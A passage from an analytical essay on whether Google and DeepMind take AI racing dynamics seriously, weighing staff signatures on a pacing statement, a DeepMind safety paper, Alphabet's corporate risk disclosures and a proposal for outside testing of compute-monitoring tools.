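The signatures on the pacing statement are more relevant to racing. The list that akrolsmir copied includes Anca Dragan, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, and Nolan also reports that Dragan signed. Thirteen of the 30 names on the DeepMind paper also appear on the list, including that of Rohin Shah, the lead author. One of the 13, Arthur Conmy, had moved to Anthropic. Other authors may also have signed, because 267 of the 1,134 signatures on that first day were anonymous.

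So at least 13 of the people who put structural risks outside their technical plan wanted somebody to build tools for pacing AI development. This fits the paper, which called for governance to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. It suggests they left these risks out to keep the plan manageable, not because they thought them unimportant. But in the statement, the signatories asked the US government to support the work, so signing it doesn't show that they think Google has a duty to do that work.

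The signatures also don't commit Google. Chan wrote that she signed in a personal capacity. Mowshowitz quotes official endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from Google. By the LinkedIn count, 1.9% of staff at Google and DeepMind signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 9.8% at Anthropic.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has said less about racing in its corporate documents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the annual reports and other public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies, including Alphabet, for 24 AI risks. They found no company that acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk. The study excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not listed companies.

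That silence is weak evidence about what a company works on. Of the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the group, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only 2 acknowledged misalignment, which DeepMind has studied for years. Still, investors and regulators who read only these documents would not learn that some of Google's safety researchers think competition could push AI development beyond anyone's control.

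Google could settle much of the doubt by letting outsiders test a monitoring tool in one of its data centres. It designs many of its own AI chips, so it could try out checks inside the chip that most developers would have to request from a supplier.
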